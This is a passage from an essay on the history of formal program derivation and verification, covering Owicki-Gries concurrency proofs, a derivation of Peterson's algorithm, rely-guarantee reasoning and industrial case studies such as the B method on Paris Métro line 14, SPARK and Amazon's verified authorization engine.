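Changes to the program are harder to deal with. Replacing one action in the ten-process program means checking the new action against 189 assertions in the other processes. If the action doesn't preserve one of those assertions, somebody has to weaken it, which may break the sequential proof of the process it belongs to. All 180 actions of the other nine processes must also preserve the weakened assertion.

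This happens even in the small example. If we add a third process that executes x := x + 4, all four original assertions become wrong, although the first two processes haven't changed. Before x := x + 1, for instance, x may now be 0, 2, 4 or 6. Replacing x := x + 2 with two separate increments also causes trouble. In a sequential program this would be a valid refinement, and here the final result is still 3. But x can now be 1 before the first process has run, so that process's precondition is false and its proof fails. A sequential programmer could take over a loop body knowing only its specification, but when processes share variables, the body's intermediate steps can also invalidate other processes' proofs.

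### From checking programs to deriving them

Feijen and van Gasteren's 1999 book, which presents the approach Holtman recalled in the 2021 debate, uses these checks to derive the program. *Progress-Based Verification and Derivation of Concurrent Programs* (Dongol, 2009) describes how the programmer starts with a simple program and the assertions it should satisfy, then uses failed proofs to work out what code to add. An assertion is *locally correct* if its own process establishes it and *globally correct* if no other process can falsify it.

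A standard exercise is *mutual exclusion*. Two processes, P0 and P1, each contain a critical section, and they must never be in their critical sections at the same time. *Locks and Barriers* (Norvell, 2009) outlines a derivation that draws on work by Dijkstra, Feijen and others.

We give each process a flag that is true while it wants or occupies its critical section. P0 sets its flag r0 to true, waits until P1's flag r1 is false, enters, and sets r0 to false when it leaves. P1 does the same with the flags exchanged. While P0 is in its critical section, we would like the assertion "r0 and not r1" to hold, because it contradicts the corresponding assertion for P1. The assertion is locally correct, because P0 has set r0 and waited for r1 to be false. But it isn't globally correct, because P1 may set r1 to true at any time.

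So we weaken the assertion with an auxiliary variable t. P0 sets t to 1 in the same atomic action that sets r0 to true, and P1 sets t to 0 when it sets r1 to true. The assertions for the two critical sections become

- A0: r0 and (not r1 or t = 0)
- A1: r1 and (not r0 or t = 1)

When P1 raises its flag, it also sets t = 0, so A0 remains true. A0 and A1 cannot both be true, because t would have to be 0 and 1 at once, so mutual exclusion holds.

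However, both processes can raise their flags and then wait for each other forever. We can fix this using A0, which requires only "not r1 or t = 0" before P0 enters. This is weaker than P0's current waiting condition, so we replace that condition with it, and t becomes an ordinary program variable. Because t is always either 0 or 1, at least one of two waiting processes can proceed.

The last step is to split the atomic pair of assignments, since ordinary machines don't set two variables at once. This needs another auxiliary variable, to mark the moment between the two assignments, and nine checks that P1 doesn't interfere with P0's assertions. Six of the nine are trivial. The result is an algorithm that Gary Peterson published in 1981:

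```
P0:  r0 := true;  t := 1;  await (not r1 or t = 0);  critical section;  r0 := false
P1:  r1 := true;  t := 0;  await (not r0 or t = 1);  critical section;  r1 := false
```

The order of the first two assignments matters. If each process set t before raising its flag, P0 could set t to 1 and pause. P1 could then set t to 0, raise its flag and enter, because r0 would still be false. P0 could then raise its flag and enter too, because t would be 0. In the derivation, this mistake shows up as a failed interference check.

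The theory of Owicki and Gries handles *safety* properties (nothing bad ever happens) much better than *progress* properties (something good eventually happens). Feijen and van Gasteren's book treats progress informally, after the derivation. Goldson and Dongol (2005), in *Concurrent Program Design in the Extended Theory of Owicki and Gries*, complain that this leaves progress largely to chance. That is a serious gap for algorithms like Dekker's, an earlier solution to mutual exclusion, because nearly all of its code is there to ensure progress. Van der Sommen, Feijen and van Gasteren (1997), in *Peterson's mutual exclusion algorithm revisited*, had already started from a formal progress requirement, and Dongol later added a general logic of progress and rules to stop a new step from introducing unwanted behaviour. Dongol's derivation of Peterson's algorithm with these additions takes about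 sixteen pages, for six labelled statements in each process.

It also arrived 28 years after the algorithm. Leslie Lamport, who worked on the same problems as Owicki and Gries, recalls in a note on *Derivation of a Simple Synchronization Algorithm* that he and Jim Saxe had already solved a problem when he tried to derive the solution. He tried because deriving concurrent algorithms "was the fashion", and he succeeded, at least informally. Derivation could also find new programs, as when a later derivation of Dekker's algorithm turned up some simpler variants, but the best-known examples had all been found by other means.

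### The on-the-fly garbage collector

The most ambitious early test was a garbage collector, which finds memory that a program can no longer reach and makes it available again. In the mid-1970s Dijkstra, Lamport and three colleagues designed one that worked while the program kept running. The collector marks every piece of memory it can reach by following pointers, then frees whatever has no mark. Because the program keeps redirecting pointers while the collector works, it must mark the new target each time.

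In their 1978 paper, the designers reported that it had been all too easy to produce a solution that looked valid to many people, sometimes for weeks, until an attempted proof exposed a bug. One mistake was to have the program mark a pointer's new target before redirecting the pointer. If the program pauses between these two steps, the collector can finish its round and erase all the marks. When the program then redirects the pointer, the target is unmarked, and the collector may free it while the program is still using it.

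The designers caught this error before publication. Mordechai Ben-Ari proposed the same wrong order in 1984 and argued that it was correct, but other researchers later found counterexamples. His main algorithm was correct, but its published proof had a flaw, which a later author essentially repeated. David Russinoff discovered the flaw about ten years afterwards, while checking a proof by machine.

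Owicki and Gries reported fairly good results from applying their method to Dijkstra's garbage collector, considering its complexity. Prensa Nieto later used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify collectors that run alongside one or more programs. Attempts at proof found errors that informal arguments had missed. But careful specialists also published wrong proofs of a very short algorithm, so hand proof was a weak guarantee at this level of difficulty.

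### Limiting what each proof has to know

In 1981, Cliff Jones proposed including interference in each process's specification. Besides a precondition and a postcondition, each process has a *rely condition*, which describes the changes it can tolerate from other processes, and a *guarantee condition*, which limits the changes it makes. Each process's guarantee condition must imply the others' rely conditions.

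For instance, every process might guarantee never to decrease x and rely on the others to do the same. No other process can then invalidate an assertion such as x ≥ 5. Replacing x := x + 2 by two increments keeps the guarantee, so the other processes' proofs don't need rechecking. The program with ten processes requires 500 checks: 210 that an assertion is preserved under its process's rely condition, 200 that an action satisfies its process's guarantee, and 90 that one process's guarantee implies another's rely condition. The Owicki-Gries method requires 37,800.

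The hard part then becomes finding the rely and guarantee conditions. For example, "never decrease x" is too weak to prove that x ends up as exactly 3. Prensa Nieto wrote in 2002 that researchers had verified very few non-trivial shared-variable programs with rely-guarantee, and that Owicki-Gries often did better on algorithms such as mutual exclusion, where every process reads and writes the same variables. More recently, *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (Hayes, Meinicke and Meiring, 2021) presents a theory for refining specifications into concurrent programs. *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (2025) covers loops and recursion, for which sequential programmers have had laws since the 1980s.

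UNITY, which Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra published in 1988, gets rid of the separate processes. A program is a set of guarded assignments that the machine executes forever in any order, as long as it executes each one infinitely often. The programmer proves invariants of the whole program and uses a "leads-to" relation to prove progress. But most software consists of commands in a particular order, and Dongol notes that UNITY makes it hard to reason about which point a process has reached or to introduce sequential composition.

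In concurrent separation logic, developed by Peter O'Hearn and Stephen Brookes, a process's proof may mention only the memory that the process owns. Data behind a lock has an invariant, and a process that takes the lock owns the data until it restores the invariant and releases the lock. Since no process can change what another one owns, that memory needs no interference checks. This suits ordinary software, where most data is private most of the time, better than it suits Peterson's algorithm. The RustBelt project has used this style of proof to verify locks and similar components of the Rust programming language. Other projects still assume that such components are correct. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026), for example, assumes that Rust's standard lock behaves as specified and leaves the proof to future work.

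### Lamport's verdict and the method's present use

Lamport had developed almost the same method independently, using flowcharts. In *Control Predicates Are Better Than Dummy Variables For Reasoning About Program Control* (1988), he showed that the natural assertions for a short mutual-exclusion program can fail the original checks even though they are true, and he called finding the right ones "a difficult art". In later commentary on his 1977 paper, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he wrote that "Owicki and Gries and I just messed things up". He had come to think that dividing the proof into assertions attached to the program text was a mistake, and that it is better to write a single global invariant, as Ed Ashcroft had done in 1975.

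Lamport also thought that most people had misunderstood the method for about ten years. It extends Floyd's method, but they took it for an extension of Hoare's, in which the proof of a whole program uses only the specifications of its parts. The Owicki-Gries method doesn't allow such a clean division. Lamport's example of the confusion is *A personal summary of the Gries-Owicki Theory* (Dijkstra, 1982). Dijkstra had welcomed the theory as the first significant step towards handling concurrency. A global invariant makes the structure of the proof clearer, and the ten-process program would need only 200 checks. But each check would involve a formula about all ten processes, so much of the work would remain.

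The method is still in use, mostly with machine support. Prensa Nieto's thesis was the first to formalize it in a theorem prover, and newer work adapts it to *weak memory*. Modern processors and compilers may delay or reorder memory operations, so P1 may still read r0 as false after P0 sets it to true. Peterson's algorithm as written above can then let both processes into their critical sections, despite its proof, which assumes that every process sees each change immediately. *Integrating Owicki-Gries for C11-Style Memory Models into Isabelle/HOL* (2020) replaces ordinary assertions about shared variables with assertions about the values each process can observe. The survey *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) cites other versions of Owicki-Gries for weak memory, as well as versions of separation logic.

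Machines can also supply some of the assertions. Model checkers, which industry adopted for distributed protocols, explore a program's possible states automatically, and related tools construct proofs by analysing its interleavings. *The Ghosts of Empires* (2025) describes how to turn such proofs into Owicki-Gries annotations, including the auxiliary variables. This relieves the programmer of the "difficult art", but the method needs a finished program, so it automates verification rather than derivation.

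## What industry adopted and what it left alone

Industry has mostly used formal methods to specify programs or to check code that programmers wrote in the usual way. Of nineteen well-known successes, two came from something like derivation by hand, four from refinement with tools, five from formal specification without full proof, and eight from proofs about code or designs that people had written themselves. The counts are rough because several projects mixed methods and companies rarely publish their failures.

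### Specifying without proving

IBM's developers turned to Z in the early 1980s because they no longer knew exactly what CICS did. Its code included patches from the late 1960s, and its specification was a huge amount of vague pseudocode. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports that the 1989 release had 268,000 lines of new or changed code, of which the team specified 37,000 fully in Z and another 11,000 partly. The developers did not attempt refinement because they thought proof would take too long. Most of the errors that got through were in the coding rather than the design.

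IBM said that Z had cut the release's total development cost by 9 percent, and that customers reported 60 percent fewer faults in the code specified in Z than in the rest. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of Z*, Finney and Fenton (1996) reviewed the public documents and concluded that these claims "have not been substantiated". The saving also looks doubtful because the fully specified lines made up about 14 percent of the release. If cost was proportional to length, Z must have cut the cost of those lines by about two thirds. They may have been unusually expensive, since they included basic services such as the storage manager, but IBM published no costs from earlier releases for comparison. In an earlier paper, *Use of software engineering, including the Z notation*, IBM had promised only fewer defects for "little additional development cost".

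The lower fault rate is more believable, though the two bodies of code did different jobs. IBM's staff attributed it to the detailed reviews that a formal specification required, which caught design errors early, but Craigen and colleagues found that Z had not spread beyond the CICS group. The laboratory later tried refinement as well. Its developers translated a Z specification by hand into the notation of the B method and used B's tools to develop the code. They handled the required functions very successfully but had more difficulty with performance, integration and maintenance.

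In 1992 the British company Praxis delivered CDIS, an information system for London's air-traffic controllers that ran on nearly a hundred computers. Praxis wrote an abstract model in VDM, a notation that serves much the same purpose as Z, and refined it into more detailed specifications of the modules. Clarke and Wing, in *Formal Methods*, report about 0.75 faults per thousand lines of delivered code, two to ten times better than comparable projects, at no net cost. Their working group included Anthony Hall of Praxis, so this is partly the company's own assessment.

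Praxis had designed some parts of CDIS formally and others informally, which allowed Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton to compare them in *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods* (1997). Before delivery, programmers made about 20 fault-related changes per thousand lines of formally designed code and about 21 per thousand lines of the rest. After delivery, the rates were 0.6 and 1.6. Pfleeger and Hatton did not think formal design alone explained this gap. They suggested that it had led to simple modules that were easy to test, and that thorough testing accounted for much of the rest of the gap. Praxis also had not assigned parts to the two methods at random, so some of the difference may come from what the parts had to do.

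Two later projects also left out proof of the code. *Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes the control system of the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges. Its developers wrote 20,000 lines of Z and 200,000 lines of C++ for the operational system, and judged refinement infeasible at that size. For FeliCa, a Japanese chip used for payments and travel tickets, a team of 50 to 60 people with no experience of formal methods wrote an executable specification in a version of VDM. They found 440 defects in the requirements and specifications, and credited the formal model with helping them find 278. They found 162 of those by reading the model and 116 by running tests on it.

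### Cleanroom

IBM's Cleanroom method, which Harlan Mills and colleagues developed in the early 1980s, came closer to derivation by hand. Developers broke a specification down into smaller functions until they reached code. The team met and checked each piece by argument, and developers did not run or debug their units. A separate group of testers then estimated the program's reliability by running it on inputs chosen to resemble real use.

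The checking used functions rather than invariants. In the division program, for example, the loop's intended function is to add r div y to q and replace r with r mod y, where mod gives the remainder. The team had to check three things. First, the loop must always stop, which it does if y is positive. Second, when y ≤ r is false, the intended function must leave q and r unchanged, which it does because r div y is then 0 and r mod y is r. Third, when y ≤ r is true, one pass followed by the intended function must give the same result as the intended function alone. It does, because the pass adds 1 to q, lowers r div y by 1 and leaves r mod y unchanged.

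Teams answered such questions in conversation and wrote no proofs. On COBOL/SF, an IBM product that reorganised tangled COBOL programs, most questions took seconds to answer and some took hours. The product had 80,000 lines, 52,000 of them new or changed, and took 70 person-months. Testing found 3.4 errors per thousand lines. Hausler's *A Recent Cleanroom Success Story* reports 2.6 for Redwing, a larger IBM product that predicted operating problems on mainframes. InformIT's *Toward Zero Defect Programming* gives an average of 2.3 across 17 projects totalling almost a million lines, counted from the first time anybody ran the code. Published estimates for ordinary code are 10 to 30 defects per thousand lines, counted after programmers had already tested their own units. The University of St Andrews' *Cleanroom experience* reports that costs were comparable with those of conventional projects.

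These figures are impressive, but they do not show how much proof contributed to them. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried a looser version of Cleanroom that relied more on careful code reading than on verification. Its first project, 40,000 lines long, had three quarters of the usual number of errors and nearly twice the usual productivity. Two further projects, of 20,000 and 150,000 lines, also had fewer errors but only normal productivity. After interviewing both organisations, Craigen and colleagues still had no "strong feeling for the formal methods used", and they noted that Cleanroom had not spread quickly within IBM despite its results.

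### Refinement with tools

In the mid-1980s the British chip maker Inmos was designing the T800, a processor with a built-in unit for floating-point arithmetic. Conventional testing of the unit was going to take months, so a second team began a correct-by-construction version in parallel. According to Woodcock and colleagues, the team formalised the international floating-point standard in Z and proved that an existing software package met it, after correcting errors in rounding and remainders. The team then used a transformation tool, which applied algebraic laws, to turn the package into microcode, the chip's lowest level of instructions. The formal version was ready at least three months before the informal one, and Inmos estimated that each month's delay would cost a million dollars. Two bugs were later found in the microcode, both introduced after the formal steps had ended, one by a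 translation program and the other by an engineer's hand optimisation.

The largest industrial use of refinement has been the *B method*, designed by Jean-Raymond Abrial. A developer writes an abstract specification of each module, called a machine, and an implementation in a restricted language that a translator can turn into Ada or C, adding refinements in between if necessary. A tool generates the proof obligations for each step and tries to prove them. Engineers used B to develop the safety-critical third of the software for driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998, and for the shuttle at Roissy airport, which followed in 2007.

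| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Person-months of interactive proof | 7.1 | 4.6 |

On line 14, people had to guide the proofs of about 2,250 obligations, or roughly 15 per working day. The developers also saved a good deal of money by skipping unit tests. But the person-months in the table exclude the time spent writing 115,000 lines of B, including the invariants.

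*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) looks back on 25 years of this work at ClearSy, the French company that maintains Atelier B, the main B tool. It reports that nobody found a bug in line 14's proved software after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in service. It also describes a typical later train controller with 233 machines, 213 implementations and only 46 refinements, so most modules went from specification to code in a single step. This is much coarser than Morgan's style of derivation, in which a ten-line program could take eight steps. The tool proved 83 percent of 23,000 obligations automatically. To make the rest easier to prove, the developers added 3,000 mathematical rules to the prover, and people had to justify about 450 of those by hand. An error in one of these rules could let the prover accept an invalid proof, so the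 rules belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to be reliable.

B lasted in railways largely because one customer, the Paris transport operator RATP, promoted the method and chose it for line 14. Alstom and Siemens, which built train control systems for much of the world, could then reuse their B models from one metro to the next. Alstom's Urbalis 400 system alone runs on more than 100 metros. The method also suits train controllers because they repeat one cycle of calculations with no parallel threads and mostly handle integers, true-or-false values and tables.

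Other industries had less to gain. ClearSy worked with the chip maker STMicroelectronics on a proved path from specification to circuit design. The circuits passed the product tests and used about as many gates as hand-made ones, but the approach "failed to find its audience". Developers had to describe the system at dozens of levels of detail, one model went through 190 iterations, and the work occupied ClearSy's best people. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that companies take up formal methods when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they make a process about ten times faster. Their example of a speed-up is a tool that checks railway data against formal rules. It cut about six months of manual checking to minutes, not counting the time to write the rules, and nobody had to change how they developed software.

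### Proofs about code that people wrote

Praxis also developed SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that left out features that make proofs difficult, such as pointers. The programmer writes the code together with annotations such as preconditions and postconditions, and tools generate proof obligations and try to prove them. Praxis called its approach *correctness by construction*, but meant something looser than Dijkstra did. Its engineers used precise notations at every stage and checked each stage before moving on, rather than calculating the code from the specification.

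Clarke and Wing report that using SPARK for the control software of Lockheed's C-130J transport aircraft saved more in testing than it cost, though they give no amounts. Better figures exist for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room using fingerprints and smart cards. The US National Security Agency commissioned Praxis to rebuild part of it as a demonstration. Three part-time engineers spent 260 person-days on the work in 2003 and produced 9,939 lines of core code, or 38 per person-day, along with 16,564 lines of annotations and comments.

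By 2009, people had found two defects in Tokeneer since its delivery. One was in code that converts seconds to tenths of a second, which overflows if the value is large enough. The tools of 2003 did not handle the proof obligations for this kind of overflow well, so Praxis had left them out. When better tools generated those obligations some years later, one remained unproved, and it led directly to the bug, which no test had caught.

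Praxis had become part of Altran by the time SPARK reached its largest scale in iFACTS, a system that helps British air-traffic controllers foresee conflicts between aircraft. The iFACTS code generated about 153,000 proof obligations, mostly to rule out run-time errors such as overflow, and the tools proved nearly 99 percent of them automatically. Proving the absence of such errors is much easier than proving that a program gives the right answer, because the rules of the language provide most of the specification.

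Verification effort varied widely across three other projects. SACEM, the predecessor of line 14's system, controls trains on a Paris suburban line with 21,000 lines of code. Validating the whole system took about 100 person-years, including proofs for the 63 percent of the code that was safety-critical. For Mondex, an electronic cash card, specialists proved by hand that the existing design met a security policy. Their 200-page proof exposed a flaw in one of the card's protocols. Researchers repeated the work with proof tools in 2006, and the Z version cost about a tenth of the original development budget. The aircraft electronics company Rockwell Collins spent more than 300 hours per instruction on proofs about one processor's microcode. On its next processor, the time per instruction fell almost tenfold, but only for the simpler instructions, and the engineers completed proofs for 54 of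 80.

### What the survey of 62 projects adds

Woodcock and colleagues collected questionnaires on 62 industrial projects between November 2007 and December 2008, including 16 in transport and 12 in finance. Respondents reported better quality on 92 percent of the projects and worse quality on none. Three times as many projects saved time as lost it.

No respondent in the review by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues disagreed that formal methods had been successful in their project. But the researchers had invited people they could reach, and those with a failed project had little reason to answer. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, by the same researchers, warns that the review "is not a statistical survey". The review shows at most that success was possible in many fields.

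The answers about cost are even less reliable. In the 62-project version, respondents reported lower costs for 37 percent of projects and higher costs for 7 percent. *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), an earlier draft by the same researchers covering 54 projects, lists lower costs for 4 percent and higher costs for 6 percent, with no data for the other 90 percent. The number of projects with reported savings rose from about two to about 23, which eight extra questionnaires cannot explain. The researchers must have counted differently or received new answers.

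Automatic model checking rose from 13 percent of projects in the 1990s to 51 percent in the 2000s. In the earlier draft, refinement fell from 33 to 22 percent over the same period, and so did proof, although with so few projects these declines could be due to chance. Three quarters of respondents intended to use similar methods again, but Bicarregui and colleagues found very few published reports of anyone doing so. More recently, ter Beek's *Formal Methods in Industry* gathered accounts from practitioners on several continents, many of them about projects outside safety-critical work, but these accounts have the same bias towards success.

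### Later cases closer to derivation

Code from MIT's Fiat Cryptography project is probably the most widely used derived code in the world. Secure web connections depend on arithmetic modulo a very large prime p, and experts used to write a separate fast routine for each prime and type of processor. One popular choice is p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A 64-bit machine can store a number modulo this p as five digits of about 51 bits each. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by p, a program can replace any result of the form a + 2²⁵⁵b with the much smaller a + 19b.

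In data refinement terms, the coupling invariant relates the five digits to the number they represent. The MIT researchers wrote general algorithms for such digits in the proof assistant Coq and proved them correct once, for every suitable prime. The user supplies a prime and a few settings, and the system specialises the algorithm, computes bounds to ensure that every intermediate result fits in a machine word, and prints C code. In *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019), Andres Erbsen and colleagues generated code for 80 primes that ran at speeds competitive with hand-written routines. Google adopted some of this code in the library that handles encryption for Chrome and Android. The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, not the rest of the connection, and it assumes that the C compiler is correct.

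DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whole vehicles in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. At the start, a *red team*, a group hired to attack the system, easily took over an ordinary quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt the software of the quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. They wrote much of the new quadcopter code in a language that rules out memory errors and generates C. They separated the components on each vehicle with seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose proof had taken about 20 person-years. In a test on Little Bird, the red team started with control of the part that ran the camera, but in six weeks they could not break out of it or disturb the flight. The proofs did not cover everything the helicopter did, and a longer or different attack might still succeed. But the test is stronger evidence than most of the developers' own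 reports, because the red team was trying to make the software fail.

*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a wider mix of methods. Since 2011, Amazon's engineers have modelled distributed protocols in Lamport's notation TLA+ and used a model checker to search the models for errors. Many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so teams also use P, a language that describes a system as state machines exchanging messages. Teams used P to check the design when Amazon's storage service S3 began to guarantee that every read returns the latest write. Another tool compares the logs of running systems with their P specifications. Amazon uses full proof only for a few components, such as cryptography and access control.

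One of these components is the engine that decides whether to allow a request, about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025) reports that Amazon's engineers found it more effective to write a new engine than to verify the old one, which was in Java. Over four years they built it in Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes specifications and proofs along with the code, and then translated it into Java. Before switching over in 2024, they compared its answers with the old engine's on about 10¹⁵ real requests. The new engine was three times as fast. The engineers developed program and proof together, as Dijkstra had advocated, but they still relied on testing to check that their specification matched the behaviour customers were used to.

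### What the successes have in common

| Way of working | Successes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation by hand, without written proofs | COBOL/SF, Redwing | 2 |
| Refinement or generation with tools | T800, line 14, Roissy shuttle, Fiat Cryptography | 4 |
| Formal specification without full proof | CICS, CDIS, Maeslant barrier, FeliCa, Amazon's protocol models | 5 |
| Proofs about code or designs that people wrote | SACEM, Mondex, Rockwell Collins's microcode, C-130J, Tokeneer, iFACTS, HACMS, Amazon's authorization engine | 8 |

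Most of these teams applied the expensive methods to a small part of the system. Line 14's developers used B for a third of the software, and Tokeneer's developers wrote the code around the core in ordinary Ada. Teams that went as far as proof often had a good source for the specification before they started. Inmos had an international standard, Fiat Cryptography had the definition of modular arithmetic, and Amazon had an engine already in service. FeliCa's developers had to work out their specification as they went, and most of the benefit they reported came from finding mistakes in it.

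Industry mostly left concurrency to other techniques. The train controllers built with B have no parallel threads, CICS's developers avoided using Z for modules with timing and locking constraints, and Amazon searches models of its protocols for errors. None of the nineteen teams derived a concurrent program by hand the way Feijen and van Gasteren did.

Reuse also cut costs substantially. Alstom could reuse its B models across many metros, and one set of proofs at MIT covered 80 primes. A company that builds a single system pays the whole cost of learning the method for one program. Still, these features do not guarantee success. The STMicroelectronics project had a narrow task, mature tools and ClearSy's most experienced people, and its circuits worked, but the project found no further users.

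## Competing explanations for the limited adoption

People who took part in this history give different reasons why derivation and proof spread so little. Some blame education and tools. Others think that most software never needed proof, or that proof could not have done for programs what it does for mathematics.

### Programmers never learned to calculate

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, a talk written in 1988, Dijkstra argued that programs differ in two ways from everything people had built before. First, a programmer has to work across time scales that differ by a factor of about a billion, from a microsecond to half an hour of computing. Second, changing a single bit can change everything the program does. Someone who tries a hammer on the smallest and largest nails can safely assume that it suits the nails in between, but nobody can make that assumption about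 a program's inputs.

Dijkstra therefore wanted programmers to reason about a program's text instead of picturing what happens when it runs. He illustrated this with the problem of covering a chessboard, missing two opposite corner squares, with 31 dominoes. This is impossible because each domino covers one white square and one black one, and the two missing corners have the same colour. The argument rules out every arrangement without the labour of trying them one by one. A proof about a loop covers all its runs in the same way.

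Dijkstra's proposed first-year course would teach logic as a kind of algebra, along with a small programming language, and require students to prove every program they wrote. The university would have no working version of the language, so that students would not be tempted to test their programs. Dijkstra reported that hundreds of students a year had taken such a course since the early 1980s. He thought such courses remained rare because universities lacked the courage to teach hard material and businesses expected computers to make life easier.

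Gries (1991) made a milder case, using a puzzle about apples. Mary has an even number M of apples and John has J, and the sum 2M + J equals a constant C. If Mary throws away half of hers, how many must John have to keep the sum at C? His new number E must satisfy 2(M/2) + E = 2M + J, so E = M + J. For example, if Mary starts with 4 and John with 2, the sum is 10, and John needs 6 once Mary has only 2. Programmers face the same problem when they write a loop body in which one assignment makes progress and another must restore the invariant. Gries thought that most computer scientists would guess an answer, test it and guess again.

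Gries wanted programmers to have enough practice with calculation to use it naturally, but he did not want them to prove every program. Many told him their problems were too big to formalize, and he replied that physicists use mathematics precisely because their problems are big.

*Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989) printed Dijkstra's talk with replies from seven colleagues. Several of them liked the idea of teaching more formal reasoning but doubted that it would solve the main problem. Maarten van Emden thought that proving every program correct would remove only the minor part of the trouble with software. The major part, he wrote, is that people don't know what they want from a complex system and often find out only by running one. William Scherlis had found that students struggled more with expressing a real problem in symbols than with manipulating the symbols. Terry Winograd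 asked how anyone would formally specify his drawing program, including what happens if he drags the cursor out of the window while drawing a rectangle.

Dijkstra answered that a specification acts as a "logical firewall" between the question of whether we want a machine that meets it and the question of how to build one. He added that his proposal concerned only an introductory course. This is a fair defence of the course, but his critics' main problem falls under the first question, which derivation can't help answer.

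### Missing tools, and what practitioners say

Dijkstra rejected the idea that programmers lacked tools, and compared the trade in them to snake oil. Industrial advocates mostly disagreed. In his well-known 1990 article *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, Anthony Hall of Praxis tried to correct some discouraging beliefs, including that formal methods are all about proving programs, require complex mathematics, raise costs and are never used on real projects. In 1996 Michael Holloway and Ricky Butler of NASA put more of the blame on researchers for offering industry inadequate tools and examples and then waiting for industry to come to them.

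Hall's later views count against the explanation that derivation was sound and lacked only training and tools. In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, he still maintained that formal specification saves money, because mistakes in requirements are the most common kind of error and cost more to fix the later they are found. But he wrote that refinement "bears very little resemblance to the real process of design". Refinement normally keeps the same operations from specification to code, whereas in a real project one specified operation may become several different machines running in parallel, with bought-in software whose interfaces nobody has properly defined. He also thought that trying to prove programs correct would make a negligible difference to the quality of delivered software, because earlier stages largely determine it. Hall had the training and had spent years on successful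 formal projects, so ignorance can't explain his opinion.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, asked 216 practitioners and researchers, mostly in Europe and North America, to rate the difficulty of seven known obstacles to formal methods. Respondents rated scalability the most difficult, followed by skills and education, and maintaining proofs the least difficult. Those who planned to use formal methods less in future rated tools the most difficult. Generating programs from specifications, the purpose closest to derivation, was a minor purpose of formal methods for respondents.

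In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, people with more than three years' experience rated scalability as tough more often than beginners did. If training were the main obstacle, we might expect the opposite, although experienced people have probably also attempted larger systems. The survey's conclusions were nearly the same as those of Austin and Parkin, who had 111 responses to a similar questionnaire in the early 1990s. Engineers still had trouble with the notation and the mathematics, and organisations still resisted changes to their way of working, although the supply of suitable tools had improved considerably.

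Another survey in 2020 asked 130 specialists in formal methods the same question, and they most often blamed engineers' lack of training. But many of these specialists teach the subject, which gives them a reason to think engineers need more training. The larger survey has a similar bias. Only 46 of its 216 respondents had never applied formal methods outside a course or laboratory, and the researchers estimated that just 1 to 2 percent of the people they reached had replied. We learn little from either survey about programmers who never considered formal methods.

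Universities may have taught so little program derivation because academics did not believe in it. According to *Technical Perspective*, most computer scientists spent 40 years dismissing the goal of formally specifying programs and proving them correct as unrealistic.

### Reliable software without proof

By the mid-1990s Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, thought events had contradicted the early warnings. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect unreliable components to severely limit the size of programs. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, which programmers changed thousands of times a year.

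Hoare also cited a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, which he said attributed only about ten of several thousand computer-related deaths to software errors. That number looks too low, because in 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers. Still, a few dozen deaths would not have changed Hoare's point much.

His explanation was mostly good engineering practice. Designers had to present their reasoning to colleagues, and managers learned early from a failed review that a project was running late. He thought testing was valuable mainly as a check on how a team worked. If a program passes severe tests the first time, its programmers have probably worked carefully, and will have taken the same care with the cases nobody tested. This partly answers Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs.

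Hoare also conjectured that fixing bugs works so well because they resemble two kinds of mosquito, one that bites immediately and one that hardly ever bites. Killing the first kind makes life comfortable even if most of the swarm survives. If a typical remaining error in a mature system causes trouble once in 5,000 years, and customers still find a hundred new errors a year, the code must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Correcting every reported error for a thousand years would remove 100,000, only a fifth of the total. Hoare concluded that at that stage both customer and supplier are better off leaving such errors alone. A complete proof would get rid of all 500,000, but most customers would hardly notice.

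Programmers also wrote a lot of defensive code. They tested again for conditions they believed impossible, ignored implausible messages, and restarted the system when something went wrong. In some systems, programs that regularly checked the main data tables and reset suspicious entries had increased the time between crashes from hours to months. By contrast, a derivation aims to justify every symbol in the program. Hoare acknowledged that nobody knew how much of a large program was defensive code of this kind, or how many problems it caused.

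He did not think the research had been wasted, because programmers had absorbed much of it indirectly:

- *Structured programming* replaces jumps from one part of a program to another with loops and choices. IBM's managers adopted it after a theorem by Böhm and Jacopini assured them that every program could do without jumps. Programs without jumps also have simpler proofs.
- *Types* declare which values a variable may hold. A compiler checks them automatically, which amounts to proving a small theorem about every program.
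- *Information hiding* keeps a module's data out of reach of the rest of the program. Researchers worked out its logic using the kind of invariant that data refinement uses to connect a set with an array.

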